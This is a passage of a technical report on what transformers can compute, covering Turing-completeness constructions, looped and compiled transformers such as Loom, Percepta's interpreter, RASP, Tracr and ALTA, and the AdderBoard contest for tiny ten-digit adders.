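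| Construction | Attention | Depth and width | Bits of precision | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hard | fixed | $\log t$ | $t$ |
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) | hard | fixed | $\log t$ | $t$ |
| Li and colleagues (2024) | softmax | fixed depth, width $\log t$ | fixed | $t\log t$ |
| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | softmax | fixed | $t$ | exponential in $t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | $\log t$ | $\log\log t$ | $t$ |

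Merrill and Sabharwal use a decoder-only model whose scratchpad needs one token per machine step, up to a constant. Li and colleagues need only fixed precision, but their positional encodings depend on the problem, and the number of parameters grows slightly faster than the running time. *Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete*, by Jiang and colleagues, uses softmax throughout and the same finite set of weights for every input length. Brösamle and Eckstein know of no other result of this kind. However, if the scratchpad doubled with every machine step, a run of 40 steps would take a trillion tokens.

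Brösamle and Eckstein instead let the network grow. Finding the head's position from an average of past moves requires precise arithmetic, because the average is a fraction. Their network instead writes the position into the scratchpad in binary at regular intervals, then adds the moves since then one by one in successive layers. It finds the latest write to a cell by binary search, using one layer per bit of the position. They wrote a program that compiles Turing machines into such networks and tested it on random machines.

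The second construction also shortens the context. The model periodically writes a summary of the tape, state and head position, then continues from that summary alone. The context therefore grows with the amount of tape the machine uses, not with its running time, although the total number of tokens is still proportional to the running time.

In all these results, the scratchpad has at least as many tokens as the machine takes steps, up to a constant. Simulating a machine that takes $n^2$ steps on an input of $n = 10{,}000$ symbols therefore needs about 100 million tokens. Turing completeness doesn't establish whether a transformer can solve the same problem with a scratchpad of a few hundred tokens, or without one. Chiang and colleagues state that the simulation fails if the transformer has to answer immediately.

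### Does a more realistic theorem predict learning better?

Brösamle and Eckstein tested this on Sudoku. They trained small transformers to reproduce the steps of a standard backtracking solver, which fills in a cell, continues, and returns to an earlier choice when it gets stuck. The Sudokus came from a collection of about 4 million particularly hard puzzles. One group of models wrote a single long scratchpad, while the other summarized the solver's state after every 512 tokens.

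A model with six layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions learned the task well with summaries. With a single scratchpad, a model of the same size did well when the solver's runs were short. When the training data included runs of up to 16,384 tokens, accuracy still collapsed well before that length.

If precision limits a fixed-size model, as in the construction by Merrill and Sabharwal, 32-bit activations should help prevent the failure. If depth and width have to grow with the context, as in the newer construction, a larger model should help. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference, but the failure disappeared with eight layers instead of six.

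The precision result is more informative than the depth result, since almost any theory would predict that a deeper network learns a hard task better. The experiment covers only one task and one family of small models, and Brösamle and Eckstein present it as a first step. They add that their theorem on finite automata still overestimates what transformers learn, because transformers are hard to train on automata.

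They also trained a larger model with summaries on puzzles whose solutions take at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which take between 1 and 9 million tokens each. The summaries kept each segment short regardless of the total length, so the model never had to handle a much longer context than in training.

### Transformers in a loop

Turing machines are awkward to program. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) simulated a machine closer to a real processor. They fed the last layer's output back into the first layer. The input sequence holds both the program and the memory, and each pass through the network updates it. Unlike a language model with a scratchpad, this network can overwrite its memory.

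Its processor needs only one instruction, SUBLEQ ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"). SUBLEQ $a,b,c$ subtracts the number in cell $a$ from the number in cell $b$ and stores the result in $b$. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction $c$. Otherwise it continues with the next instruction. To add $x$ to $y$, a program can subtract $x$ from a cell containing zero, which leaves $-x$, and then subtract $-x$ from $y$. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough for any computation. Giannou and colleagues also describe how a single network with fixed weights, programmed only through its input, can emulate a calculator, a linear algebra library and even training by backpropagation.

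Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, reports that the SUBLEQ computer takes ten layers: one to fetch the instruction, two to read the operands, three to subtract, one to write and three to branch. Loom has 22 instructions and needs eight layers. Its default version stores everything in a table of 155 rows and 1,024 columns, with 32 columns for intermediate results, 64 for memory and 928 for the program. Each pass executes one instruction. The first layer matches the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, against the columns' position codes. The network then reads the operands, computes, writes the result and sets the new program counter. The last layer rounds the stored bits back to $-1$ or $1$, so errors don't accumulate over thousands of passes.

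Loom's only arithmetic operation is subtraction, and an earlier layer prepares the operands for it. The network adds by subtracting a negated number and copies a value by subtracting zero from it.

The subtraction $a-b$ takes a single feed-forward layer. For the bit with place value $P$, the layer computes $D$, the difference between the remainders of $a$ and $b$ after division by $2P$. The result bit is 1 if $D$ is at least $P$ or lies between $-P$ and $-1$. In $5-3$, the remainders for $P=2$ are 1 and 3, so $D=-2$ and the bit is 1. For $P=1$ and $P=4$, $D$ is 0 and 2, and both bits are 0. The answer is 010, or 2. Each bit requires three threshold tests, and each test uses a pair of ReLU units, like the step test in the previous section. Turkcan proved the method correct for exact inputs and checked all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

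A compiler translates a subset of C into Loom's instructions. A Sudoku solver takes 284 instructions and a playable Snake game takes 210. All the weights come from formulas, 99.9% of them are zero, and the others have only 27 distinct values. The machine passed all 111 tests, and its results matched those of a conventional interpreter for the same instructions. Turkcan wrote the tests, but the source code is public.

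Loom is a small, slow computer. It works with 8-bit numbers and has a fixed amount of memory, so it isn't Turing complete in the strict sense. A pass takes about 10 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and a single move in Snake takes about 84 passes, or about 0.8 seconds.

### Percepta's interpreter and two-dimensional heads

In March 2026 the company Percepta published a transformer that executes programs in its own output. Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) advertise "arbitrary C programs for millions of steps". The post itself, *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), describes an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that C programs can be compiled into. The network receives the program as part of the prompt and writes out the execution as a growing log, with at most five tokens per instruction. It uses running sums to track the current instruction and the height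 of the stack, much as Pérez and colleagues track the Turing machine's head. It retrieves values from memory by looking them up in the log.

The published architecture has seven layers and a 36-dimensional residual stream split among 18 heads. Each head's queries and keys therefore have only two numbers, which makes the lookups fast. Excluding the token tables, the architecture has about 64,000 weights, far too few for a useful language model.

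A transformer that has written $t$ tokens normally compares its next query with all $t$ stored keys, so the work per token grows with $t$ and the total work grows as $t^2$. If the keys are two-dimensional, each key is a point in the plane and the query is a direction. The key with the highest dot product is the point furthest in that direction, which is always on the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band around the points would form. As the direction turns, the furthest point moves along the hull in order, so the network's software can keep the hull sorted and find the right point by binary search in time proportional to $\log t$. For a million points on the hull, that takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million.

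Memory needs only two dimensions because the quadratic lookup uses two-dimensional keys. Address $j$ becomes the point $(2j,-j^2)$, and address $i$ is the furthest point in the direction of the query $(i,1)$. The post prints $j^2$ without the minus sign, but then the lookup would always return the largest address. A program may write to the same address more than once, and adding a small bonus for later entries to the second coordinate can make the lookup return the most recent one.

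The shortcut finds only the highest-scoring key, so it works for hard attention but not for ordinary softmax, whose output depends on every key. Tzamos suggests approximating softmax by applying it to only the $k$ highest-scoring keys. He also reports more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, 100% accuracy on hard Sudoku benchmarks, and a solution to one famously difficult puzzle in under three minutes.

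Tzamos is less clear about where the weights came from. He writes that "the model learns an interpreter whose behavior is encoded in its weights", which suggests training, but in the next sentence he refers to "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights". Elsewhere he says that the team implemented the interpreter inside the weights, and he guarantees correct execution whenever the compiled solver is correct, which training alone would not justify. The weights were therefore most likely compiled, but he does not explain how the compiler works.

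The post came without code or weights, according to a software architect who rebuilt the idea with an AI system over a day and a half and described the work in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* on austegard.com. The rebuilt network has the same 36 dimensions and two-dimensional heads, but only 12 instructions and 964 compiled parameters. Its output matched a conventional interpreter's token for token on every test program. The architect measured a 35-fold speedup for lookups among 50,000 entries.

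In its account, the AI system concludes that Percepta's core claim is "validated", which goes too far. The rebuild makes the design credible, but it doesn't test Percepta's own model, its speed or its Sudoku results. Another project inspired by the post, *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, has published a model with 258,000 parameters. It needs custom code to run because some of its heads look up single values and others compute sums. Because it is a separate model, it can't confirm Percepta's figures either.

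### Universality and training

None of these machines learned to compute from examples, and the proofs don't show that a network could. Pérez and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the original transformer struggles with inputs longer than those in its training data.

The rebuild on austegard.com includes a small, informal test of this. Before compiling the weights, its makers spent several rounds trying to train a transformer to execute the same kind of programs. With an easy-to-hard curriculum, it reached 39 perfect runs out of 50. It learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but could not reliably add them while working out which instruction to execute. The compiled version worked as soon as they returned to it. They had no graphics card and tried only a few training setups, so training might succeed with more computing power and more setups.

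To narrow this gap, some researchers train models on scratchpads that spell out the steps of a Turing machine, a format called Turing Programs. Others insert ready-made processors into pretrained language models.

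## Programming languages that compile to transformer weights

A programmer can write C for Loom without thinking about attention heads, whereas the operations of RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, correspond to heads and feed-forward layers. A RASP program therefore shows roughly how many layers and heads it needs. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav worked out the layout of the network but not its weights. Two later systems, Tracr and ALTA, produce both.

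### The operations of RASP

A RASP variable is either a sequence with one entry per input position or a table that marks which positions each position reads from. Every program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (0, 1, 2 and so on). Entry-by-entry operations on sequences, such as `indices + 1`, correspond to a feed-forward layer. RASP allows almost any function here, because a large enough feed-forward layer can approximate almost any function.

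Information moves between positions only through `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equal" or "less than". It returns a table of true and false values, with one row per query and one column per key. For each row, `aggregate` then averages the values of a third sequence at the positions marked true. If the first row selects the first position, the second row the first two and the third row all three, aggregating the values 10, 20 and 30 gives 10, 15 and 20.

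A third operation, `selector_width`, returns the number of selected positions in each row. An attention head can only average, so it needs a beginning-of-sequence token to compute this count. The head attends to that token as well as to the $w$ selected positions, and it reads a 1 from the token and a 0 from everywhere else. Its output is $1/(w+1)$, from which a feed-forward layer can recover $w$. If there is no such token, RASP uses the first input position instead and needs a second head to check whether the row had selected that position.

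RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, since a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers.

### A sorter that handles repeated numbers

The paper sorter at the start of this report drops the second 5 when it receives 5, 5, 3. The RASP sorter doesn't. It relies on the fact that a token's place in the sorted list is the number of tokens that belong before it:

```
before = select(tokens, tokens, <)
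         or (select(tokens, tokens, ==) and select(indices, indices, <))
target = selector_width(before)
output = aggregate(select(target, indices, ==), tokens)
```

For each token, `before` selects every smaller token, and also every equal token that stands earlier in the list. On 5, 5, 3 this gives:

| Position | Token | Positions in `before` | `target` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 and 2 | 2 |
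| 2 | 3 | none | 0 |

With a beginning-of-sequence token, the first head outputs 1/2, 1/3 and 1, which the feed-forward layer turns into the targets 1, 2 and 0. In the last line, each output position attends to the token whose target equals that position's index. Position 0 attends to the 3, position 1 to the first 5 and position 2 to the second 5, so the output is 3, 5, 5.

RASP's own compiler puts each `aggregate` into an attention head, in a layer after everything the head depends on. It puts each entry-by-entry function into the earliest feed-forward layer where the inputs are ready. It compiles the sorter to two layers with one head each. The program doesn't determine how wide the residual stream has to be.

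### Training transformers of the predicted size

If the layout is right, a transformer of that size should be able to do the task. Weiss and colleagues tested this on eight tasks. For each, they trained four transformers of the predicted size on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens, varying the learning rate and how fast it decayed. The best of the four exceeded 99.5% test accuracy on seven tasks. On the eighth, listing the distinct tokens of a sequence from most to least frequent, it reached 96%.

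They then removed a head or a layer to see whether the predicted size was also necessary. The table gives average accuracy in percent over the training runs. In the last column, the network has one fewer layer but twice as many heads in each remaining layer.

| Task | Layers, heads | Predicted size | One head fewer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, double heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
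| Histogram | 1, 2 | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Most frequent | 3, 2 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Brackets, one type | 2, 1 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Brackets, two types | 3, 1 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |

The double histogram task is to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. In the bracket tasks, the network must classify the brackets up to each position as balanced, still possible to balance, or already wrong. The size for two bracket types assumes an extra operation that RASP lacks, and the pure RASP program needs four layers.

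Accuracy at reversing a string falls sharply when the transformer is trained without a second layer. In the RASP program, the first layer computes the length of the string, and the second uses it to find the token at the opposite end. On brackets, a smaller transformer loses only a few points of accuracy. A drop in accuracy shows that these training runs failed at the smaller size, but suitable weights may still exist.

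Sorting didn't need its second layer. The attention patterns of the one-layer networks were nearly uniform, and Weiss and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit the fixed alphabet of 100 tokens. A single averaging head can find how often each token occurs. If the list contains one 3 and two 5s, the network can use those counts to compute, separately at each position, which number belongs there. The RASP program works for any alphabet, but that generality gave no advantage on the training data.

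Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a trained network uses the programmed method, so Weiss and colleagues also compared its attention patterns with the program's by eye. Only the histogram task with a beginning-of-sequence token matched fully. The network trained to reverse strings matched in part. Its second-layer head attended to the opposite end of the string, as in the program. The program's first head computes the length by attending evenly to the whole string, while the trained one favoured the last position. That position's index is one less than the length, so it may have served the same purpose. On the other six tasks the patterns did not match.

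For three of those six, Weiss and colleagues trained new networks with an added penalty for attention weights that differed from the program's. These networks reached at least 99% accuracy with attention patterns that resembled the program's. Training could therefore find the program's method, although without the penalty it had found a different one. Accuracy on the frequency task rose to 99.9%, but the new network also trained for 250 epochs instead of 100, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

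### How Tracr produces the weights

Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into weights in six steps. Its main sorting example is the program above without the clause for equal tokens, so it again assumes that no number repeats. The published listing compares tokens with ≤, but the description and the position numbering require <.

Tracr first traces the program into a graph of operations that starts from `tokens` and `indices` and ends at the sorted list. It then infers which values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary is finite and the user specifies a maximum length. The inferred set may include values that never occur. For lists of up to ten numbers, a target position can take only a few whole-number values, so Tracr can reserve one dimension for each. Because of the length limit, Tracr's networks are per-length constructions.

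In the third step, Tracr translates each node separately. Functions become the lookup tables and piecewise approximations described earlier, with the approximations fitted to the values that can occur. A `select` becomes a table of attention scores, with 1 for selected pairs and 0 for the rest. The beginning-of-sequence token usually gets a score of 1/2, so it receives the attention only if a row selects nothing, but it gets 1 when the head computes a `selector_width`. Tracr then multiplies all scores by 100. In the usual case, a selected position scores 50 more than the token, so softmax comes very close to hard attention.

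In the fourth step, Tracr assigns the pieces to layers. It finds the longest chain of operations leading to each node, then uses rules of thumb to merge pieces that can run in parallel. The result is always correct but may have more layers than necessary. In the fifth step, Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which stay the same throughout the network. The last step joins parallel pieces, splits the score tables into query and key matrices, and produces the value and output matrices.

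The sorter has two layers. The first head and feed-forward layer compute the target positions, the second head moves the tokens, and the last feed-forward layer does nothing. Idle parts are common because every Tracr layer contains attention followed by a feed-forward step. The 14-dimensional network for letter fractions also has two layers, although it needs only one head and one feed-forward step. A program that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from that of opening ones also fits into two layers because it computes both fractions in parallel.

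### What Tracr cannot compile

Tracr rejects most combinations of selectors, including the `or` in the general sorter. Suppose two selectors each give a score of 1 to the pairs they select, and a head adds the scores. Pairs that satisfy both conditions get 2, pairs that satisfy one get 1 and the rest get 0. This works for `and`, because multiplying the scores by 100 gives all the weight to the pairs scoring 2. For `or`, pairs scoring 1 and 2 should share the weight equally, but the same multiplication gives it all to those scoring 2. Lindner and colleagues prove that for selectors over separate variables no other score table solves this, except in special cases.

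A programmer can get around the restriction by creating a new variable that holds a pair of values, but this variable needs a dimension for every possible pair, so combining two variables with 50 values each takes 2,500 dimensions. Repeated numbers can be handled with fewer dimensions by adding a small multiple of the position to each number before sorting. Adding a third of the position turns 5, 5, 3 into 5, 5.33, 3.67, which has no ties. This addition requires an extra feed-forward step before the first useful head, so the sorter takes three layers instead of the two in RASP's predicted layout.

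In Tracr, keys and queries must be one-hot, and a head can fetch a one-hot value only if it never attends to more than one token. Tracr also cannot express a probability distribution over next tokens, which is what a language model outputs. Still, with some rewriting, Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for all the tasks in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

### Squeezing a compiled network

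Tracr's layout uses more dimensions than necessary, which made it possible to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. To study it, Lindner and colleagues applied the compression mentioned earlier, training a single matrix while keeping all the compiled weights frozen. Every layer reads from and writes to the smaller residual stream through that matrix. The loss penalized wrong outputs and any difference between a layer's output and that of the same layer in the original network.

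Each original dimension of the letter-fraction network had a known meaning, so the matrix showed which information had been kept. At eight dimensions, the code for the letter x, the marker for x's and the final fraction mostly had dimensions of their own. The matrix dropped the codes for the other letters, which the task doesn't need. The position codes overlapped, which does little harm because each token has only one position. The code for x and the marker partly shared a direction, presumably because they carry nearly the same information.

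The compressed sorter sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the target position, which Tracr stores in one-hot form but the compressed network appeared to store as a single number. Even with all weights frozen except those doing the compression, and a penalty for deviating from the original, gradient descent changed how the network represented a variable. The compiler's labels therefore no longer describe the compressed network exactly.

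Tracr's main purpose is to supply networks with known workings, on which researchers can test interpretability tools. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points to two collections of RASP programs, with 121 and 86 entries. GPT-4 wrote the larger one. Other work goes from weights to programs. Some of it trains transformers under constraints that make them readable as code. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) instead trains a decompiler on random programs and their compiled weights.

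### Loops and sparse rules in ALTA

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and compiler that remove some of Tracr's restrictions. ALTA programs can loop. The compiler gives every layer the same weights, so each layer runs one pass through the loop, and a program can specify a variable that determines when the network stops. The network can therefore use more layers for longer inputs, without a scratchpad.

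ALTA also replaces Tracr's lookup tables with rules of the form "if these conditions hold, set this variable to that value". Each rule takes one hidden unit. The unit adds up the dimensions for its $N$ conditions, subtracts $N-1$ and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1, so it is 1 only if all conditions hold. Its output weights subtract the variable's old one-hot value and add the new one. Recognizing 1,000 particular five-letter words takes 1,000 units with rules, while a table of all five-letter strings over 26 letters would need almost 12 million.

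The saving depends on the program. ALTA can run a SUBLEQ computer, which has only one type of instruction, using three layers per executed instruction, while Shaw and colleagues count nine for the looped transformer by Giannou and colleagues. But the number of rules ALTA needs for this grows with the cube of the number of possible memory values, reaching the order of 17 million for 8-bit numbers.

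### Training on a program's intermediate steps

Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to study why training fails to find algorithms that a transformer can represent. Their main test was parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones.

One program computes the parity of the string from left to right. Each position starts with its own bit as its parity, and the first position is treated as done. In each layer, a position whose left neighbour is done combines the neighbour's parity with its own by exclusive-or, and is then done too. On 1, 0, 1 the parities become 1, 1, 1 after one layer and 1, 1, 0 after two. The last parity is 0, so the number of ones is even. A string of $n$ bits takes $n-1$ layers, but the program needs only seven rules and two heads. Shaw and colleagues wrote one version that finds the neighbour by its absolute position number and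 another that attends one step to the left. A third program uses a single layer, in which one head counts the ones and the feed-forward layer looks up whether that count is even.

All three are correct when compiled. To see whether a network could learn them, Shaw and colleagues ran each program on strings of up to 20 bits and recorded every variable before and after each feed-forward step. They then trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce these steps, a method they call trace supervision. The attention heads and embeddings still came from the compiler, so this is much easier than learning the whole algorithm. For comparison, they trained eight ordinary transformers end to end, on inputs and correct outputs only. These had 8 or 40 layers, with or without shared weights, and used absolute or relative positions. Every network scored 100% on strings of up to 20 bits. The table gives the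 accuracy in percent on longer strings, where guessing would score about 50.

| Training | Strings of 21 to 40 bits | Strings with more than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the sequential program, relative positions | 100 | 100 |
| Steps of the sequential program, absolute positions | 52 | 51 |
| Steps of the counting program | 78 | 50 |
| End to end, eight variants | 49–65 | 48–52 |

The absolute version, in the second row, fails because it needs codes for positions 21 and up, which the training data don't specify. The counting program, in the third row, fails because it needs a separate rule for each count, and strings of up to 20 bits never require the rule for 21 ones. It still gets long strings right if they contain few enough ones, which is why it scores 78%.

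Shaw and colleagues predicted these results without training anything, by removing from each program whatever the training set never used and running the rest on longer strings. The stripped-down programs failed in the same places as the trained networks. They also proved a theorem that helps explain why. A set of rules is minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change an output on that set. For a loss that combines the error on the recorded steps with a penalty on large weights, a minimal set compiles to a strict local minimum in each weight separately, so a slight change to any one weight raises the loss. If the set isn't minimal, some nonzero weight has no effect on the training examples, and the penalty pulls it toward zero. The theorem covers only the feed-forward weights, one at a time, and doesn't guarantee that training arrives at the minimum.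 It still gives theoretical support to the intuition that led the designers of RASP-L, a restricted variant of RASP, to rule out the counting program.

The end-to-end results are harder to explain by missing information. A network with 40 layers, shared weights and relative positions could represent the sequential program for every test string, but it scored 54% on the longer ones. Networks with relative positions did somewhat better than chance on long strings only because some of those strings contained 20 ones or fewer. When strings had more than 20 ones, the networks gave the same answer, right or wrong, to every string with the same number of ones. The stripped-down counting program behaves the same way, although similar errors don't prove that the networks count internally.

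Training did not find the sequential program, although that program has seven rules and the counting program has 31, so training does not seem to favour programs with few rules. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training favours algorithms that need few layers.

### Commands and actions

A similar pattern appears on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. Its hardest test sets require longer action sequences than the training examples do, or combine familiar parts in new ways. The ALTA program parses the command into a tree, then uses the tree to produce the actions, and it solves every example. Its feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units, although its variables allow more than $10^{60}$ combinations of values. It still solves every hard test example after the parts that no training example uses are removed,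 so the training data contain enough information to specify the program.

The program can take up to 512 layers, so Shaw and colleagues trained transformers end to end with as many as 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers. Every network fitted the training data, including those with two encoder layers. On the hard test sets the networks scored between 1% and 13%, and adding layers did not help. Shaw and colleagues again suspect a bias toward algorithms that need few layers.

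The comparison with the compiled program isn't exact. The trained networks had separate encoders and decoders, while ALTA compiles to an encoder alone. They also had 512 hidden units in each feed-forward layer and 8 heads per layer, compared with nearly 2,000 units and 13 heads in the compiled program, so they may have been too small to hold that program. Shaw and colleagues report trace supervision only for parity, so their results don't show whether a network could learn the SCAN program from its intermediate steps.

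## Ten-digit addition: the smallest hand-set and the smallest trained transformers

AdderBoard is a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains it, had asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest network they could. Claude Code returned one with 6,080 parameters (weights and biases), and Codex one with 1,644. Other people soon built far smaller ones, some by training and some by setting the weights by hand. AdderBoard ranks trained and hand-set networks separately on the same test.

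### Rules and test

An entry must have at least one attention layer and write the sum one digit at a time, with each digit fed back as input. The code that runs it must be generic enough to run a different task with different weights. Entrants may choose the input format, for example by writing the numbers backwards. Trained entries may use any learning algorithm that isn't specific to addition.

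An entry qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums exactly right. The checking script also runs ten edge cases, including the longest possible carries. A value that appears in several places counts as one parameter. Learned positional encodings count, but those produced by a fixed formula don't. In April 2026, entries on the hand-coded list had from 10 to 197 parameters, and those on the trained list had from 62 to 6,080.

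Carries cause most of the difficulty. When the two digits in a column add up to 9, a carry from the right passes through to the column on the left. Only one column in ten adds up to 9, so a long chain like the one in 9999999999 + 1 almost never turns up at random. A set of 10,000 random sums contains, on average, only about 0.2 in which a carry passes through five or more such columns in a row. A perfect score on random sums is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle long chains.

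### An adder that never computes a carry

In *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, Litzenberger (2026) explains a hand-set network with two layers and a five-dimensional residual stream, which AdderBoard lists at 36 parameters. He pads the numbers with zeros and keeps the digits in their normal order, so a two-digit problem would read 27+35=062. The network computes the whole sum in a single activation, then outputs its digits from left to right.

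Litzenberger's transformer needs the place value of each digit. One head in its first layer uses ALiBi, a positional scheme that lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between positions. The slope is $\ln 10$, so each additional position divides the attention weight by ten. The head attends to the start token, the plus sign and the equals sign, which serve as markers. From one digit to the next, the weight on the most recent marker falls tenfold, as place values do. The markers are 11 positions apart in the ten-digit task, so the same series restarts for the second number. After the equals sign, it restarts with a negative sign.

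The first feed-forward layer multiplies each digit by its place value, which turns 27 into 20 and 7, and 35 into 30 and 5. An averaging head in the second layer then returns the running sum of these products divided by the number of positions. Litzenberger keeps that division and divides the numbers on the other side of the comparison by the same count, which another head in the first layer supplies as a fraction.

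The last feed-forward layer gives each possible digit $d$ the score

$$\text{score}(d)=-\left|R-\left(d+\tfrac12\right)P\right|,$$

where $R$ is the part of the sum that the network still has to write and $P$ is the place value of the next digit. The digit with the highest score is the next output. For 27 + 35:

| Left to write, $R$ | Place value, $P$ | Closest values of $(d+\frac12)P$ | Output |
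|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 100 | 50 for 0, then 150 for 1 | 0 |
| 62 | 10 | 65 for 6, then 55 for 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 for 1 and 2.5 for 2, a tie | 2, after rounding up |

Each digit the network writes enters the total with a negative sign, so $R$ drops from 62 to 2 after the network writes the 6. At the last position $R$ is a whole number and always lies halfway between two candidates, so Litzenberger has the network round up there. The carry from 7 + 5 needs no separate handling because it is already part of the 62.

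Ordinary softmax would break the tenfold steps because it divides each weight by the total of all the weights. Litzenberger uses a variant that adds 1 to this total, and he lowers the relevant scores by 30. The exponentials are then at most about $10^{-13}$, so the denominator is practically 1 and the weights keep their ratio of ten. If a single marker had a score of zero before the decay, its first three weights would be 0.5, 0.091 and 0.0099, which could not serve as place values.

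The network also needs 64-bit floating-point numbers, because one activation has to hold the sum exactly. The largest possible sum, 19,999,999,998, takes 35 bits. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, but a 32-bit number has only 24. Around 15 billion, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 1,024 apart, so roughly the last three digits of the sum would be lost.

Litzenberger doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this method. The output scores are so large that they would probably make training unstable, and almost nobody trains in 64-bit arithmetic.

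A weighted sum over a few columns needs far less precision and is still enough to find most carries. In 27 + 35, the tens column adds up to 5 and the units column to 12. Adding a tenth of the units column to the tens column gives $5+1.2=6.2$, and the whole part, 6, includes the carry. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, proposed this method with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on three neighbouring columns. It fails only when a carry comes from further away, and he estimated its accuracy at 99.5%, which looks like the accuracy per digit. A ten-digit sum has eight places where the failure can occur, so nearly 4% of random sums would contain an error, too many for AdderBoard's test.

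Liu also trained a network with 181 parameters. It learned weights for neighbouring columns in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, the weighting he had worked out by hand. The network moves information with short convolutions, which combine a few neighbouring positions with fixed weights, so it could represent this pattern directly. It has no attention and would not qualify for AdderBoard.

### Reading the carry from the last digit written

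The 10-parameter network at the top of the April list has a single layer and a two-dimensional residual stream. In October, Ganesan (2026) reported a 5-parameter network in *Infinity Machine*. An AI agent designed it in eight minutes and set its weights without training. The network got all 10,010 sums right in AdderBoard's checking script with each of three random seeds. Ganesan has submitted it to AdderBoard.

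This network receives and writes the lowest digit first. A fixed positional encoding that repeats every 11 positions lines up the digits of each column, and the rules do not count it toward the number of parameters. One head averages the two digits of the current column, and doubling the result gives the column's sum $s$. The other head returns $(s'-o')/3$, where $s'$ is the previous column's sum and $o'$ is the digit the network wrote for that column.

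That difference contains the carry. If the previous column produced none, the written digit is either $s'$ or $s'+1$, so $s'-o'$ is 0 or $-1$. If it did produce one, the written digit is lower by ten, and the difference is 10 or 9. A steep gate with its threshold at 4.5 turns this into a carry $c$ of 0 or 1. Each digit $k$ then gets the score

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{10}\,(s+c-k)\right),$$

which is highest when $k$ equals $s+c$, apart from any multiple of ten.

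For 27 + 35, the first column gives 12, and the network writes 2. In the second step, $12-2=10$, so there is a carry, and the network writes $2+3+1=6$. In the third step, $(2+3)-6=-1$, so there is no carry, and the network writes 0. No activation has to hold the full sum, so the method avoids the precision problem of the 36-parameter network.

### A 57-parameter adder found by training

The smallest trained network on the April list has 62 parameters. In March, Zarechnev (2026) had reported a 57-parameter network in *MicroAdder* that got all 10,010 sums right, but the list includes only his earlier 67-parameter network. He worked with the AI system Claude. In the project's GitHub repository, *MicroAdder* (under his username, evindor), he calls the report "not a real scientific paper" and describes it as a weekend project. The code and training command are public, and a run takes about five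 minutes.

The trained network also has one layer and works from the lowest digit up. Two of its five residual dimensions encode the token and three encode the position. The ten digits lie on an arc of a circle, 7.7 degrees apart, so a radius, a starting angle and a step size specify the whole embedding table. Attention scores depend only on position, and the head uses them to collect the relevant digits. Two units in the feed-forward layer detect the carry with thresholds, and the output layer compares the result with the ten points on the arc. A version with only one such unit got about 60% of the digits right.

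In Ganesan's network the digits go all the way around the circle, so 12 and 2 are the same point. The trained network's arc covers only 69 degrees, and its geometry doesn't remove the ten automatically.

Zarechnev is inconsistent about how the carry reaches the next digit. In the introduction he argues that the network can't use the digits it has already written and has to predict carries from the input. Later he says the 57-parameter version, unlike his larger networks, passes carries through its output. This is possible, because the lower digits of the answer are already in the context, and Ganesan's network works this way.

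He cut a network from 242 parameters to 57 in twelve steps, often by looking at what training had left unused. One row of the matrix that produces queries and keys had weights near zero, so he removed it. The digits lay on an ellipse whose two radii differed by 0.5%, so he made it a circle. In the last step, he used one matrix for three jobs, which saved ten parameters. Some restrictions that had failed in larger networks worked in smaller ones. For example, sharing one set of normalization weights failed at 170 parameters but worked at 74.

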